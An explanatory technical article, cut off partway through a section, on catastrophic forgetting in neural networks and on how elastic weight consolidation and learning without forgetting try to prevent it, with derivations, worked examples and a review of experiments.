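# Elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting: how they try to prevent forgetting in neural networks, and where they fall short

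## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what counts as preventing it?

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on an earlier task when a neural network trains on a later one. For example, if an image classifier that can tell cats from dogs is trained further on only cows and horses, it will usually become good at telling cows from horses but much worse at telling cats from dogs. Researchers have known about this since the late 1980s, and it remains a central obstacle to continual learning, which aims to keep teaching a network new things without retraining it from scratch each time.

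Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and learning without forgetting (LwF) are two of the best-known remedies. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed EWC, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) proposed LwF, which trains on the new task while keeping the network's outputs close to those it gave before. Neither needs the old task's data, which makes both methods attractive but also causes many of their problems.

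### What training does to a network

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a fixed function. What the network has learned is stored in the values of its weights.

In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score for each possible class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

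$$p_o = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_o$ is the logit of class $o$. Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because they must sum to one, raising the logit of one class takes probability away from all the others.

The loss is a number for how wrong the network is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the correct class in the example is the one with probability 0.67, the loss is 0.41. If it is the one with probability 0.09, the loss is 2.41. Training tries to make the average loss over the training examples small, and it does so by gradient descent. For every weight $\theta_i$, the algorithm works out how steeply the loss $L$ rises or falls as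 that weight changes, and then moves the weight a small step downhill:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and training takes thousands of steps.

### Why the old task goes

When training on the old task ends, the network's weights give a low loss on that task. Training on the new task then adjusts the weights to reduce the new loss, which has no term for the old task, so it changes weights that the old task depends on as freely as weights that the old task doesn't use. According to van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, the network usually ends up competent at the new task and poor at the old one.

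In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that a neural network can quickly lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within one to five rounds of training on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. Earlier researchers had expected some forgetting but thought it would be mild. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

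People also lose old material when they learn new material that resembles it, but they lose it gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to use the word "catastrophic". In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss in models of a different task, recognising items seen earlier. His networks also had trouble telling studied items from new ones, and they did not steadily get better at this with more learning, though a model of memory should.

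French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the network's use of one set of weights for every input. This sharing lets the network generalise to cases it has not seen, but it also means that no part of the network belongs to the old task alone. He adds that the loss landscape has "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights wrecks earlier learning. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that the same network can learn both tasks if examples of the two are mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause, at least in the standard demonstrations.

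Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, measured how long a network took to relearn old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later studies found deeper forgetting. Most experiments on EWC and LwF measure accuracy on test examples, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the network retains but can no longer express.

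### Doing without the old data

According to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners at many companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all their data at regular intervals. They do this despite the expense because continuing to train the existing network, even on old and new data together, often gives poor results.

EWC and LwF are meant for cases where people cannot reuse the old data or would rather not. Li and Hoiem note that the data may never have been recorded, may belong to someone else, or may be too cumbersome to use again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues are concerned that the amount of data to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Privacy is another common reason. For example, a hospital might be allowed to keep a model but required to delete the scans used to train it. Work on today's large models also adopts this constraint. In *Revisiting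 Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still aim to do well on all tasks so far without storing any past data.

Some users cannot keep old training data, but others can. Where the law allows it and disks are cheap, storing a few hundred old images costs very little, so elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting should be compared with methods that do store them. Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new training. Other methods give each task its own parameters, up to a whole separate network, so that new training cannot change the parameters an old task uses.

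### The same digits, three different problems

Whether a method has prevented forgetting depends on what the network has to do at test time. The standard illustration uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides it into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. The network trains on one pair at a time, without returning to earlier pairs. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) describes three ways to test the network after this training.

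In the task-incremental setting, the network receives each image together with the task it belongs to. Given a 7 from the fourth pair of digits, it only has to choose between 6 and 7. Each task can have its own output layer, or "head", and the tester switches to the right one. Learning several musical instruments is similar, since a player always knows which instrument they are playing.

In the domain-incremental setting, the network receives no task label, but the question is the same for every task. For the digits, it could be whether the number is even or odd. All five tasks share two outputs, and the network can answer correctly without working out which pair of digits an image came from. Driving in changing weather is an everyday example.

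In the class-incremental setting, the network must identify which of the ten digits an image shows, without being told which task the image belongs to. In effect, it has to infer the task as well as solve it. For example, it must tell a 1 from a 2, although it never saw both in the same stretch of training.

Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning differ in the function the network must learn. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of tasks and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of labels within a task. Task-incremental learning requires a function $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$, so the network is given the task. Domain-incremental learning requires $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$. Class-incremental learning requires $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$, so the network must predict the task as well as the label.

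Telling a network which task a test example comes from can make the test easier. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out that in the extreme case where each task contains a single class, naming the task gives away the answer. They regard testing without the label as harder and more practical. That seems right for a general image classifier, but a system that knows which customer or camera it is serving already has the label.

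### Keeping score

The plainest measure is average accuracy. Write $a_{k,j}$ for the share of task $j$'s test images that the network classifies correctly after training on tasks 1 to $k$. Average accuracy after task $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$$

Average accuracy doesn't show which tasks a network does badly on. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The first network lacks stability, which is how well a network keeps its old performance, and the second lacks plasticity, which is how well it learns new tasks. Increasing one tends to reduce the other, and both EWC and LwF have a penalty strength $\lambda$ that controls this tradeoff.

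Chaudhry and colleagues put numbers on both faults. Their measure of forgetting for task $j$ is the best accuracy the network ever had on that task, minus its accuracy now:

$$\text{forgetting}_j = \max\left(a_{j,j},\; a_{j+1,j},\; \dots,\; a_{k-1,j}\right) - a_{k,j}$$

Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after training on task 1, 0.8 after task 2, 0.6 after task 3 and 0.5 after task 4. Forgetting is the drop from the peak, which is 0.3. Backward transfer, a related measure from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), starts from the accuracy right after training on task 1, so it shows a drop of only 0.2 and leaves out the gain from task 2. Chaudhry and colleagues call a lack of plasticity intransigence. They measure it by training a reference model on all the data so far, then subtracting the tested network's accuracy on the newest task from the reference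 model's.

That reference model is an example of joint training, which means training on the data of all tasks together. Joint training is the usual upper reference point. The lower one is fine-tuning, which means training further on the new data with no protection for the old task. A method succeeds to the extent that it closes the gap between them. Van de Ven and colleagues measured both on Split MNIST, with the digits paired at random, and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, at the end of training.

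| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, fine-tuning | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| Split MNIST, joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Split CIFAR-100, joint training | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

The score of 19.89 is close to the 20 that a network would get by answering perfectly on the last pair and getting everything wrong on the other four. When the task label is supplied, the same unprotected training scores 84.32, where guessing would score 50. So a claim that a method "prevents forgetting" means little unless the reader knows the setting.

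Fine-tuning is also too weak a baseline when the network is told which task it is doing. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that the fairer comparison is a set of small separate networks, one for each task, with the same total number of parameters. These networks cannot forget, and they scored 99.57% on Split MNIST and 76.83% on Split CIFAR-100. To be worth using in this setting, a method has to beat them, which means that learning one task has to help with another.

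Accuracy can also fall because the classification problem gets harder. On Split CIFAR-100, a network trained jointly on all the data scores 78.78 when it chooses among ten classes, but 49.78 when it chooses among a hundred. In class-incremental learning, the number of classes to choose from grows as tasks arrive, and the forgetting measure wrongly counts the added difficulty as memory loss. For this reason, *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of image-classification methods, relies mainly on average accuracy.

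The reference points also vary a little from paper to paper. In Li and Hoiem's experiments, fine-tuning keeps the old task's output layer fixed and typically uses a low learning rate to limit drift, so it changes the network less than the name suggests. They also compare their method with feature extraction, which freezes all the old weights and trains only a new output layer. This preserves performance on the old task but usually does worse on the new one, because the frozen layers lack some features the new task needs.

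### Starting from a large model

Much of the early work trained small networks from scratch. Recent research more often adapts a pretrained model, a large network already trained on broad data, to one task after another. An early result suggested that pretraining might help. French reports that McRae and Hetherington eliminated interference by first training a network on random samples from the same domain, provided that the domain had plenty of regular structure.

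Adapting every weight of a large model is expensive, and a common shortcut is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Take one of the model's weight matrices, $W_0$, and freeze it. Then add the product of two much smaller matrices and train only those:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If $A$ is 1,000 by 8 and $B$ is 8 by 1,000, only 16,000 numbers need training. The inner dimension, 8 here, is the rank. Freezing $W_0$ does not by itself protect an old task, because the network computes with the sum $W_0 + AB$. If $A$ and $B$ are trained on one task and then on another, the network's answers on the old task can shift just as they would in an ordinary network.

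## How does EWC decide which weights to hold?

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, compare the EWC penalty to a set of springs. Each spring ties one weight to its value at the end of training on the old task, with a stiffness proportional to the weight's importance for that task.

The word "elastic" refers to the springs, and "consolidation" comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way through later learning. If experimenters selectively erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reasoned that a network might keep old skills in a similar way if some of its weights became harder to change.

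### Two weights

A network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the effect. Suppose its loss on the old task is

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10a^2 + 0.1b^2\right)$$

and training on that task has ended at the minimum, $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. Moving $a$ by some amount costs the old task 100 times as much as moving $b$ by the same amount. The loss on the new task is

$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 2)^2$$

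so any pair of weights that adds up to 2 solves the new task perfectly.

Plain gradient descent on $L_B$ moves both weights equally, because $L_B$ has the same slope in both, and it stops at (1, 1). The new loss is then 0, but the old loss has risen from 0 to 5.05, and nearly all of that increase comes from the change in $a$.

A simple remedy is to put the same spring on both weights, with a stiffness of 5.05, the average of 10 and 0.1. The penalty is then $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5.05\,(a^2 + b^2)$, and training stops with both weights at about 0.28. The old loss is only 0.41, but the new loss is 1.03, about half its starting value.

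EWC gives $a$ a spring of stiffness 10 and $b$ a spring of stiffness 0.1. With penalty strength $\lambda = 1$, training stops where both slopes of the combined loss are zero:

$$a + b - 2 + 10a = 0, \qquad a + b - 2 + 0.1b = 0$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $b = 100a$, and substituting this back gives $a \approx 0.018$ and $b \approx 1.80$. Almost all of the change is therefore in the weight that the old task barely uses.

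| | $a$ | $b$ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain gradient descent | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty, 5.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.020 | 1.96 | 0.19 | 0.0002 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.018 | 1.80 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Raising $\lambda$ improves performance on the old task and worsens it on the new one, but even at $\lambda = 0.1$ the old loss is far below the 5.05 of plain training. However, this example is a favorable case for EWC because the old loss is exactly quadratic and has no term that multiplies $a$ by $b$. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is therefore identical to the old loss, and EWC finds the same answer as joint training. The loss of a real network is more complicated, and EWC has to approximate it.

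### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the penalty by treating training as a problem in probability. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Instead of asking for the single best $\theta$, one can ask how probable each possible $\theta$ is, given the data. This distribution is called the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives its logarithm:

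$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(\mathcal{D})$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss, because the cross-entropy summed over the examples is the negative log-probability of their labels. The second is the prior, which gives the probability of each $\theta$ before any data arrived. The third does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not affect which weights are best.

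Now split the data into an old dataset $\mathcal{D}_A$ and a new one $\mathcal{D}_B$, and apply the rule again when the new data arrive:

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A, \mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$$

The posterior from the old task is now the prior for the new one. The equation is still exact if the two datasets are independent given the weights, and the old data affect the choice of $\theta$ only through $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$. Someone who could store that distribution could delete the old data without changing the choice of $\theta$.

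Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote the last term as $\log p(\mathcal{D}_B)$, which Huszár (2017) corrects to $\log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$ in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. The two datasets are not independent when the weights are unknown, because the old data carry information about the weights and therefore about the new data. The error is harmless, since the term does not contain $\theta$.

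Nobody can store the exact posterior over millions of weights, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions. This step is the Laplace approximation, and Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, works through its algebra. When training on the old task ends, the weights $\theta^*_A$ sit at a minimum of $-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$. Around any point, a smooth function is approximately a constant, plus a slope term, plus a curvature term. At a minimum the slope is zero, which leaves

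$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_A)^\top H \, (\theta - \theta^*_A)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. A distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, in this case with centre $\theta^*_A$ and precision (the inverse of variance) $H$. The higher a weight's precision, the narrower the range of values that fit the old data about as well as its value in $\theta^*_A$.

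A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a million million entries, so EWC simplifies further. It first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, whose diagonal entry for weight $i$ is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \bigg|_{\theta = \theta^*_A} \right)^2 \right]$$

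$F_i$ is the squared slope of a label's log-probability with respect to weight $i$, averaged over many inputs and labels. The inputs $x$ come from the old task, and each label $y$ is drawn at random from the probabilities that the trained network gives for its input. Programmers estimate this average in several ways, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe theirs. A large $F_i$ means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change the network's predictions on old inputs.

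Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons for using the Fisher information. Near a minimum it equals the second derivative of the loss, it can be computed from first derivatives alone, and it is never negative. A negative importance would reward a weight for moving away from its old value. According to Huszár, using the Fisher information in place of the second derivative also assumes that the network's predictions on the old task are close to perfect.

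EWC then keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one number per weight, and so ignores how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes in another. It also drops the original prior $p(\theta)$. With these simplifications, and with the signs reversed so that training minimises, the loss for the new task is

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda \sum_i F_i \, \delta_i^2, \qquad \delta_i = \theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}$$

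where $\delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ since training on the old task ended.

The derivation fixes the penalty strength at $N_A$, the number of old training examples, where the EWC formula has an adjustable $\lambda$. If the new loss is an average over $N_B$ examples instead of a sum, as it is in most code, the matching value is $N_A / N_B$, or 1 for two tasks of equal size. Huszár explains $\lambda$ as a replacement for $N_A$ that gives the user more control. The Laplace approximation becomes exact only as the data grow without limit, and with finite data it tends to make the posterior too narrow. In practice, researchers set the overall strength of the springs by searching for the $\lambda$ that works best, so the Bayesian argument supports only their relative stiffness.

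### The algorithm

For two tasks, EWC works as follows.

1. Train on the old task as usual, then save a copy of the weights, $\theta^*_A$.
2. While the old data are still available, pass old examples through the trained network, average the squared gradients, and save the result, $F_i$, for each weight.
3. Discard the old data.
4. Train on the new task, starting from $\theta^*_A$, with the update

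$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \left( \frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \theta_i} + \lambda F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}) \right)$$

The second term in the brackets is the pull of the spring. At the first step every weight is still at its old value, so there is no pull, and the step is the same as in fine-tuning. The pull grows as a weight moves away. Training settles when the two terms cancel, which happens at

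$$\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i} = -\frac{1}{\lambda F_i} \, \frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \theta_i}$$

For the same push from the new task, a weight moves in inverse proportion to its importance. In the two-weight example, the new loss ends with a slope of −0.18 in both directions, so $a$ ends at 0.18/10 = 0.018 and $b$ at 0.18/0.1 = 1.8. The penalty does not restrict a weight with $F_i = 0$.

EWC stores two extra numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance, regardless of the size of the old dataset. Computing the Fisher information, which gives the importances, takes time proportional to the number of weights and the number of examples. For a third task, the user can either add a second penalty or merge the two into one, a choice that matters over long sequences of tasks. EWC computes the importances when training switches tasks, so it requires known task boundaries.

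### Is there a good solution nearby?

EWC can only help if some setting of the weights near $\theta^*_A$, the solution to the old task, works for both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect one to exist because large networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than the task requires. Many different settings then perform equally well on the new task, and at least one is likely to be close to $\theta^*_A$.

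In the two-weight example, the solutions to the new task form a line, and one of them, at about (0.02, 1.98), raises the old task's loss by only 0.2. If the new task had instead required $a$ to be exactly 2, the old loss would have been at least 20, however stiff the springs were. Aich draws each task's acceptable solutions as a region and says that EWC assumes all the tasks' regions overlap.

*Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) gives some direct evidence for this. Its experiments trained a network on one task, then trained a copy further on both tasks together. On rotated MNIST digits and on CIFAR photographs, the loss stayed low all along the straight line from the first task's solution to the joint one. This is closer to what EWC needs than the general claim that there are many solutions, because EWC's quadratic penalty treats the old loss as a bowl around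 $\theta^*_A$. The penalty would be a poor guide to a joint solution separated from $\theta^*_A$ by a region of high loss. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) adds that a network which replays a small stored sample of old data also ends up in the first task's low-loss region. Both experiments show that a suitable solution exists, but they used old data to reach it, whereas EWC has to find it from the importances alone.

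*Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) suggests that a bigger network can forget less. In its theory, a linear model's forgetting becomes arbitrarily small when the ratio of parameters to training examples is large enough. In practice, the benefit depends on how long the network trains. Earlier work had found that wide networks forget less, but *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this advantage disappears when the networks train to convergence on each task. Extra weights may make a joint solution possible, but they don't make plain gradient descent find it, which is an argument for adding a penalty.

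### Earlier quadratic penalties

Before EWC, other methods had also used a quadratic penalty in place of old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues name two and say both had worked only on small models.

French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, used the same expansion around the old solution, but with the full Hessian instead of its diagonal. They assumed that the old patterns were no longer available, so they estimated the curvature by sending random inputs through the trained network. In one simulation, a network with 32 hidden units learned four patterns and then four more designed to clash with them. It got 10.25% of the first four correct after standard training and 67.5% with the quadratic penalty. In another, a tiny network learned the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress one at a time. With the penalty, it relearned earlier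 records in an average of 16.9 rounds of training, compared with 30.8 without it.

French and Chater's matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so it becomes unmanageable as networks grow. They suggested a diagonal version, with one entry per weight, but did not test it. EWC is close to that version, except that it measures importance on real examples from the old task, while they are still available, rather than on random inputs. Random inputs may be adequate for a network with 16 yes-or-no inputs, but they are less likely to work for images because random pixels look nothing like photographs.

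The other predecessor is ELLA (Ruvolo and Eaton, 2013), a method for learning many related tasks in turn. It also replaces each task's loss with a second-order expansion around that task's own best weights, so it doesn't need to revisit the old examples. This is exact for linear models with squared error. However, the computation for each update grows with the cube of the number of weights per task, which is manageable for linear or logistic regression but infeasible for a deep network.

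### Scrambled digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on deep networks with permuted MNIST. For each task they chose one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and applied it to every image. A fully connected network treats all pixel positions alike, so each scrambled version is as hard to learn as the original. Because the labels are always the digits 0 to 9, the network never has to tell new classes from old ones, which makes this a domain-incremental test.

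In the first experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units trained on three permutations, with 20 passes through the data for each. Plain gradient descent began to lose the first task once training on the second started, and lost more of it during the third. A uniform penalty, with the same stiffness for every weight, preserved the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC learned the later tasks while still performing well on the earlier ones. The two-weight table has the same pattern. EWC's advantage over the uniform penalty shows that the gain comes from knowing which weights matter.

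Their second experiment compared EWC with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, had found that dropout was consistently the best training method they tried, both for learning a new task and for remembering the old one. Earlier work of this kind had got reasonable results on at most two permutations.

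To give dropout a fair chance, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, with layers of 400 to 2,000 units, and stopped training on a task when the validation error began to rise. They measured that error on all the permutations so far, so dropout had some help from old-task images, which a method without old data would not normally have. Dropout still got steadily worse as the number of tasks grew, while EWC's error rose only modestly. Choosing $\lambda$ by search has a similar problem in practice, because someone has to score each candidate on the old tasks.

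### Do tasks share weights?

A network that learns several tasks under EWC might give each task its own weights, or it might use the same weights for several. To find out, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher matrices of pairs of tasks. They scaled each matrix so that its diagonal summed to one and then computed an overlap score between 0 and 1. For diagonal matrices, the score reduces to

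$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{\hat{F}_{1,i} \, \hat{F}_{2,i}}$$

where $\hat{F}_{1,i}$ is weight $i$'s share of the total importance for the first task, and $\hat{F}_{2,i}$ is its share for the second. If the tasks rely on entirely different weights, every product is zero and so is the overlap. If the shares are identical, the overlap is 1.

This experiment used a deeper network, with six hidden layers of 100 units, and two degrees of scrambling. When the tasks differed only in a central square of 8 by 8 pixels, the overlap was high in every layer. When they differed in a square of 26 by 26 pixels, almost the whole image, the overlap was low in the early layers and higher near the output. This makes sense because early layers have to undo each task's own scrambling, while later layers can match digit shapes to digit names the same way for every task. So EWC does not simply divide the network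 among the tasks.

### When the network fills up

The version of the paper that Kirkpatrick and colleagues prepared for the journal *PNAS* in January 2017 adds an experiment simple enough to analyse with exact formulas. A linear network with 1,000 weights had to associate random binary patterns with binary outcomes, one after another. They measured how clearly the network could still recall the first pattern, using a signal-to-noise ratio.

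At first, plain gradient descent and EWC performed almost the same. With gradient descent, the signal faded slowly until the number of patterns approached the number of weights, and then it fell exponentially. With EWC, the signal kept fading at the slow rate throughout, and the network retained a larger share of the patterns around the point where the two methods diverged.

Once the number of patterns exceeded the network's capacity, EWC did worse than plain gradient descent. Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain that under EWC weights can only become stiffer, so the network cannot drop old memories to make room for new ones. When it is full, it can reach a state in which it can neither recall old patterns nor store new ones. They did not see this in their more realistic experiments, they think because those networks were well below capacity. If so, good results on a short series of tasks do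 not show how EWC will behave on a long one.

### Ten Atari games

The most ambitious test used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last few screen images of a game and estimates the future score each possible action would lead to. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew 10 sets of 10 games from a pool of 19 Atari 2600 games that a separate DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. They ran each set with 4 random seeds. The agent played one game at a time for long stretches, in random order, and sometimes returned to an earlier game.

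The penalty was only one part of the system. The network had about four times as many parameters as a standard DQN. All the games shared the main weights, but each game had its own bias (a number added to a unit's input) and gain (a number that multiplies it) for each unit. The agent also kept a separate replay buffer of recent experience for each game. A task-recognition module identified the current game and could add a new one to its list when no known game fitted. At each switch between games, the agent computed the Fisher from 100 small batches drawn from the replay buffer. It protected a game only after 20 million frames of play, with a penalty strength of 400 that Kirkpatrick and colleagues found by search.

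Each game's score ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. Agents trained without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, and their total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games, and their total kept rising over hundreds of millions of frames. Telling the agent which game it was playing, instead of having the recognition module work it out, improved the score only modestly.

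These agents still fell short of ten separate DQNs, one for each game. The design also makes it hard to say how much the penalty would achieve without the extra parts. The scores of the two kinds of agent began to differ only when the agents returned to protected games, so the totals reflect further practice as well as memory.

EWC helped much less in a smaller recent test. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to park a simulated car in four layouts that differed only in the angle of the spaces, with 500,000 steps for each. They used PPO, which discards its experience after each round of updates, with and without a form of EWC in which the importances of older tasks can fade. Without EWC, success on earlier layouts fell by about 90 percentage points on average (backward transfer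 of −0.904). With the best EWC setting, it fell by about 76 points (−0.764).

The forgetting was not due to a lack of capacity. When the same agent trained on all four layouts mixed together, its success rates were close to those of agents trained on a single layout. Nolle and colleagues tried $\lambda$ only from 0.5 to 10. Values of $\lambda$ from different experiments are not directly comparable, so a much stronger penalty might have preserved more. At $\lambda = 10$, however, the agent's learning already transferred less to layouts it had not yet trained on.

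### Testing the importances with noise

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that their agents did not match ten separate networks partly because the Fisher measured the importance of weights poorly. To test this, they trained an agent on a single game, such as Breakout, then added random noise to its weights and recorded its score over ten full games, drawing new noise at every time step. If the Fisher measures importance correctly, noise on weights with low Fisher values should do little harm.

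Tests on games showed that the diagonal Fisher is a partly accurate measure of which weights matter. In every game tested, adding equal noise to all the weights lowered the score more than adding noise scaled by the inverse of the Fisher, which puts more noise on weights that EWC would leave free and less on weights that it would hold.

They then confined the noise to directions in which the Fisher is zero. This noise did as much damage as the noise shaped by the inverse Fisher, even though the approximation implies that the network's output does not depend on these directions at all. EWC does not penalize movement along them, so new training can move the weights any distance in these directions.

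A Fisher value of zero can be misleading because it describes only the immediate surroundings of one point. Suppose the old loss in the two-weight example were $5a^2 + b^4$ instead. At (0, 0) its curvature in $b$ is zero, so EWC would give $b$ no protection, and training on the new task would end at (0, 2), where the old loss is 16. Plain gradient descent would still end at (1, 1), where the old loss is only 6, so EWC would do worse than no protection. Something similar can happen in a real network when a unit outputs zero for all the old examples. Small changes to the weights feeding that unit have no effect, but a larger change can switch it on.

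Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant" and that its chief limitation was probably that it underestimates parameter uncertainty. The second point makes more sense as a remark about the importances than about the weights. In the Gaussian picture, a Fisher value of zero already means unlimited uncertainty about a weight, which the noise test suggests is too much. But EWC estimates the importances at a single setting of the weights and then treats them as exact. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this reliance on a single point a significant weakness, and their early experiments suggested that Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight, might give better estimates.

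## How is a weight's importance measured, and how much does the measure matter?

The noise tests on Atari games cast doubt on the Fisher information as a measure of importance, even when a program computes it as defined. Many programs compute it in other ways. Kirkpatrick and colleagues published no official code, so other researchers wrote their own. Van de Ven found several versions online and compared five of them.

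### Five ways to compute the Fisher

Here $g_i(x, y)$ is the slope of $\log p(y \mid x)$ with respect to weight $i$, measured at the end of training on the old task. The five versions differ in how they average $g_i^2$ over the old inputs and over the network's predicted labels.

The exact version uses every old example and every possible label:

$$F_i^{\text{exact}} = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{x} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, g_i(x, y)^2$$

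This requires a separate gradient for each class of each example. With 50,000 images and 100 classes, that is five million gradients.

One way to save time is to apply the same formula to a random sample $S$ of $n$ old examples. Van de Ven used 500:

$$F_i^{\text{exact}(n)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in S} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, g_i(x, y)^2$$

Another is to keep all the examples but draw a single label $c_x$ for each one, at random, from the network's predictions:

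$$F_i^{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{x} g_i(x, c_x)^2$$

This is right on average, but it is noisier than the exact version because it depends on which labels come up.

The empirical Fisher also computes one gradient per example, but uses the recorded correct label $y_x$:

$$F_i^{\text{empirical}} = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{x} g_i(x, y_x)^2$$

It looks almost the same as the sampled version, but it measures something different, because the labels no longer come from the network.

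The batched version adds up the gradients of a whole batch $\mathcal{B}$ of examples before squaring, and then averages over the $M$ batches:

$$F_i^{\text{batched}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\mathcal{B}} \left( \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} g_i(x, y_x) \right)^2$$

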